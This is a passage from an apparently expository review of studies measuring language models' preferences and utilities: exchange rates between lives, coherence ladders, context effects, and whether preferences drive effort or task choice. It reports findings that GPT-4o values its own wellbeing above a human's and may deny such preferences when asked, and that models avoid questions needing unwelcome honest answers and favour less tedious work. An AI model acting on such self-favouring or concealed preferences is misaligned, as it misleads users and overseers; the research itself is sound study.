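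The accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). Cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with a quarter if choices were made by coin flip. As models improved, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which a good ranking alone doesn't guarantee. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

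The 92% should be interpreted with care, partly because many random pairs are easy to predict. Almost any source of text would rank a kayak above an asteroid impact. A single ranking can predict these pairs correctly and still miss the systematic departures that led Chawla and colleagues to fit several rankings. The outcomes in the held-out pairs also already had utilities from other comparisons. Plan V was a harder test because it was a new outcome, so a table with one number per outcome had no entry for it.

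Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple linear predictor to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance for a small Llama model, but for Llama 3.3 70B it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary fit. Something in the larger model's activations therefore varies with its answers, although this doesn't establish that the model uses it to choose.

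### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. For each kind of good X, such as lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of several quantities N and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two quantities of different goods are equivalent if their curves give them the same utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It may deny such preferences if asked directly.

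An exchange rate is far more sensitive than a ranking. If two goods have curves with the same slope a and their utilities differ by d at equal quantities, the exchange rate is e raised to the power d/a. Suppose the goods are lives in two countries, with invented values of 0.2 for a, 0.46 for d, and 1 for the standard deviation of the error in a comparison. The model then picks the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, yet the exchange rate is about 10 to 1. The slope needs as much scrutiny as the preference, because a shallow curve can turn a modest preference into a large exchange rate.

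A model's answers also depend on what it assumes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their statements describe the world relative to a baseline that the question doesn't specify. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to the statement that it has been. Beliefs and utilities are then as hard to separate as they were in Ana's bookings. The researchers found little sign of distortion in practice, but they didn't fix a common baseline.

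### Altering the questions

Inferred utilities should stay much the same when only the presentation of a question changes. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options, and placed the questions inside long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Asking each question with the options in both orders also matters, because some models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Averaging the two orders cancels this bias, but it also makes a model that always answers "A" appear indifferent between every pair of options.

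Other alterations should change the answer in a known direction. If Ana prefers a dinner at which Ben is slightly annoyed to some other plan, she should still prefer it when he isn't annoyed at all. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one relevant quality. They kept 100 of these sets after people and another language model checked them. Sixteen model configurations compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.

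For each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement, a model passes if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement over the fixed one never falls from one rung to the next. On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. When asked to compare two rungs directly, they picked the one intended to be better 97.3% of the time on average, so disagreement with the intended order can't explain the failures.

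Coherence didn't simply rise with size. The table gives the share of passes for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without a stage of reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
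| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Reasoning helped all three GPT models a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 39% on questions about personal freedom.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the seven rungs counts as a failure. Suppose an agent's true rates on two neighbouring rungs are 50% and 60%. With 20 independent answers on each, the higher rung would still score lower by chance about one time in five. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by running the models at temperature 0, at which a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so most of the dips are probably real.

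But a real dip can occur without a cycle. If a model picks rung 4 over some statement 92% of the time and rung 5 over the same statement 72% of the time, it still prefers both rungs to the statement. Thurstone's model, with a separate error size for each outcome, can produce these figures when rung 5 has the higher utility. This happens, for example, if the statement has a mean utility of 0 and an error standard deviation of 0.5, rung 4 has 1 and 0.5, and rung 5 has 1.2 and 2. Only a dip that crosses 50% is inconsistent with every ranking that keeps the rungs in order.

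The score can also make a model look better than it is. A rate that stays at 0% or 100% on all seven rungs passes, although it gives no evidence that the quality affected the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, 58% of its curves had a statistically significant trend, the smallest share of any model.

The ladders were still quite informative. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model to 80% of the comparisons, then used it to predict the rest from the rung. Given one trial in which a model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the fitted model gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the rung labels were shuffled. So the models respond to how desirable an outcome is, but one number per statement misses many of the finer differences.

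### Moving to another context

Rewording a question doesn't change its purpose, but a language model usually makes choices while doing some task, and the task may affect those choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason briefly before choosing. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs 20 times in every context, for a total of 122,500 votes per model.

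The broad order of outcomes stayed similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings from two contexts. But for the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The changes were largest for animals and human lives, and smallest for world events, which included extremes such as nuclear war. Among outcomes about human lives, Qwen's rankings in its two most different contexts had a correlation of only 0.42. The correlation over all 50 outcomes can stay high despite such changes because it depends mostly on outcomes that are far apart.

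Some of the changes affect preferences that worry safety researchers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also compared the sizes of utilities. In each of five contexts, they set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of that spread comes from comparing only the extremes. If the contexts differed only by chance errors of about 20%, the largest ratio would typically still be about 1.6 times the smallest. These ratios also differ from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, which count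 how many units of one good equal another. The two would agree only if utility rose in proportion to quantity, but the fitted curves were logarithmic.

A companion experiment, in which the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy, provides stronger evidence that context matters more than wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the randomness of the answers.

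An observer could read the changes as shifts in what the model favours or in what it thinks the reader expects. Trhlik and colleagues leave separating the two to future work. The same problem arises when Ana ranks lunches differently with Ben listening. Leaving out the context doesn't remove its influence. The rankings from questions with no task attached differed more from the others than the rankings for news, school essays or video scripts did, so they are a poor substitute for an average.

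### Do preferred outcomes improve the work?

A utility function that predicts all of an agent's answers on a questionnaire may still fail to predict anything else the agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and political policies. The 28 fits, one for each model in each area, predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and each predicted at least 88.9%.

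The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes. In other comparisons Zhou and Ackerman changed something else in the prompt, to check that the quality of the work could move at all:

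| Comparison | Which entry | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | Urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' own preferences had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, even when the gap in utility was larger. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with no stated outcome. The result was similar when they could reason before writing essays.

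One reply is that an agent can value an outcome without working harder for it. A model with no aversion to effort should do its best for any outcome it values at all, so entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes should win equally often. But the models were not doing their best, because urging them to try harder improved their work even though both prompts in that comparison promised money for a children's hospital. So either they have some aversion to effort, or the hospital was not enough reason for them to do their best. The urging might also have worked by giving the models information about what the judges wanted, since it led to longer texts with rarer words. And the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, in which case the promised money gave them no reason to try.

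The result also has limited scope because, in three of the four areas, both outcomes in a pair involved saving someone, so the low-ranked one was usually still good. It is therefore most informative about the kind of preference behind the alarming exchange rates, such as favouring one nationality over another. Harmful outcomes did make the models' work worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. But they chose these outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, and did not measure each model's utilities for them.

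Other behaviour follows stated preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, while the results for task performance were mixed or null. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Where preferences predicted behaviour, the model was choosing between outcomes or recommending one, which is a different sort of decision from how well to write an essay.

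### Choosing a task and then doing it

Someone who says she would take the longer walk may choose differently if she has to start walking. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models act on their choices. Each model picked one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then had to begin that task.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a set of items and doing twice as many. They chose the smaller set more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in models with greater general ability. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome and strongly favoured what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions.

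To write the leisure questions, Wang and colleagues first let the models write about anything they liked, then worked backwards to questions that would lead to similar texts. This is close to the test an observer wants, because the models' free behaviour in one setting predicted their choices in another. But some of the appeal may lie in how the questions were written. The leisure questions were synthetic, while the other categories came from real Quora users, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions.

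Models choosing between professional tasks favoured scientific and technical work over real estate. Across the experiments, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. This is consistent with the uneven results for GPT-5.4, because a model can have few cycles among tasks and still show dips on a finely graded ladder.

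Having to do the task makes the choice more than hypothetical, but the consequences may not matter to a model as they would to a person, who gets bored and loses time. Wang and colleagues avoid this issue by defining a preference as a disposition to choose. Their results show that models have such dispositions for tasks. However, they fitted new utilities to the task choices, so the study doesn't test whether utilities for lives or policies predict a model's behavior.

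### What the utility reading can still claim

A defender of the utility reading could accept all these results. People also contradict themselves on close comparisons, answer differently in front of different audiences, and do their jobs equally well whether they like a cause or merely accept it. Few economists conclude from this that people have no preferences. A utility function is a summary of choices, and these summaries predict more than nine in ten held-out answers, keep broadly the same order across contexts, and match many recommendations and open-ended choices. The null result on writing may reflect good training, just as a good translator's work doesn't get worse when she cares less about the client.

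This is a good defence of the claim that language models have broad and fairly stable rankings, but a weaker defence of the exchange rates, which depend on the details that changed with context. It also doesn't show how much of a ranking is specific to one model. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, so one model's utilities might predict many of another's answers. A better test would use only pairs on which models disagree, and compare how well a model's own utilities and those of other models predict its choices.

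The critics' results could also support different conclusions, which call for different responses. One is that the model has no stable utilities, in which case a fitted utility function would predict badly even on new questions in the same context. The high held-out accuracy rules this out for the broad ranking, but it remains plausible for some fine distinctions, such as those about personal freedom. For these, an observer should report that the answers don't determine a numerical utility.

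If utilities depend on context, a fitted utility function should predict choices well in the context where the observer collected the answers and less well elsewhere. The results on news articles and Reddit posts fit this pattern, at least for outcomes with similar utilities and for the size of the gaps between utilities. An observer can still use the fitted utilities if they come from the context in which the model will act.

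A model's utilities might also be stable in every questionnaire and still not drive its actions. The writing experiment supports this for one kind of action, as does the gap that Abels and colleagues found between models' test answers and their play in social dilemmas. More questions, however careful, would not reveal the problem, so the observer has to measure the behaviour that matters, such as the quality of an essay or the restaurant that Ana's assistant books. More than one of these conclusions can be true of the same model, for different outcomes or different kinds of action.

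| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The function fits old answers but gets a new plan wrong, as with V | Attributes interact, or the record lacks one | Add a term for the combination, then test it on another new plan |
| Answers change with the order of the options | Position bias | Ask in both orders and estimate the bias separately |
| An option wins less often after an improvement | Close utilities, uneven errors, or wording that changes something else | Compare the two versions directly, and check whether the dip crosses 50% |
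| The order holds across contexts but the gaps change | The context affects the utilities or the answers | Fit each context separately and report the range |
| The function predicts answers but not actions | The agent doubts the consequences, or something else drives the action | Check what the agent believes, and test on the action itself |
| Another agent's utilities predict the answers equally well | The comparisons are too easy | Use pairs on which the agents disagree |
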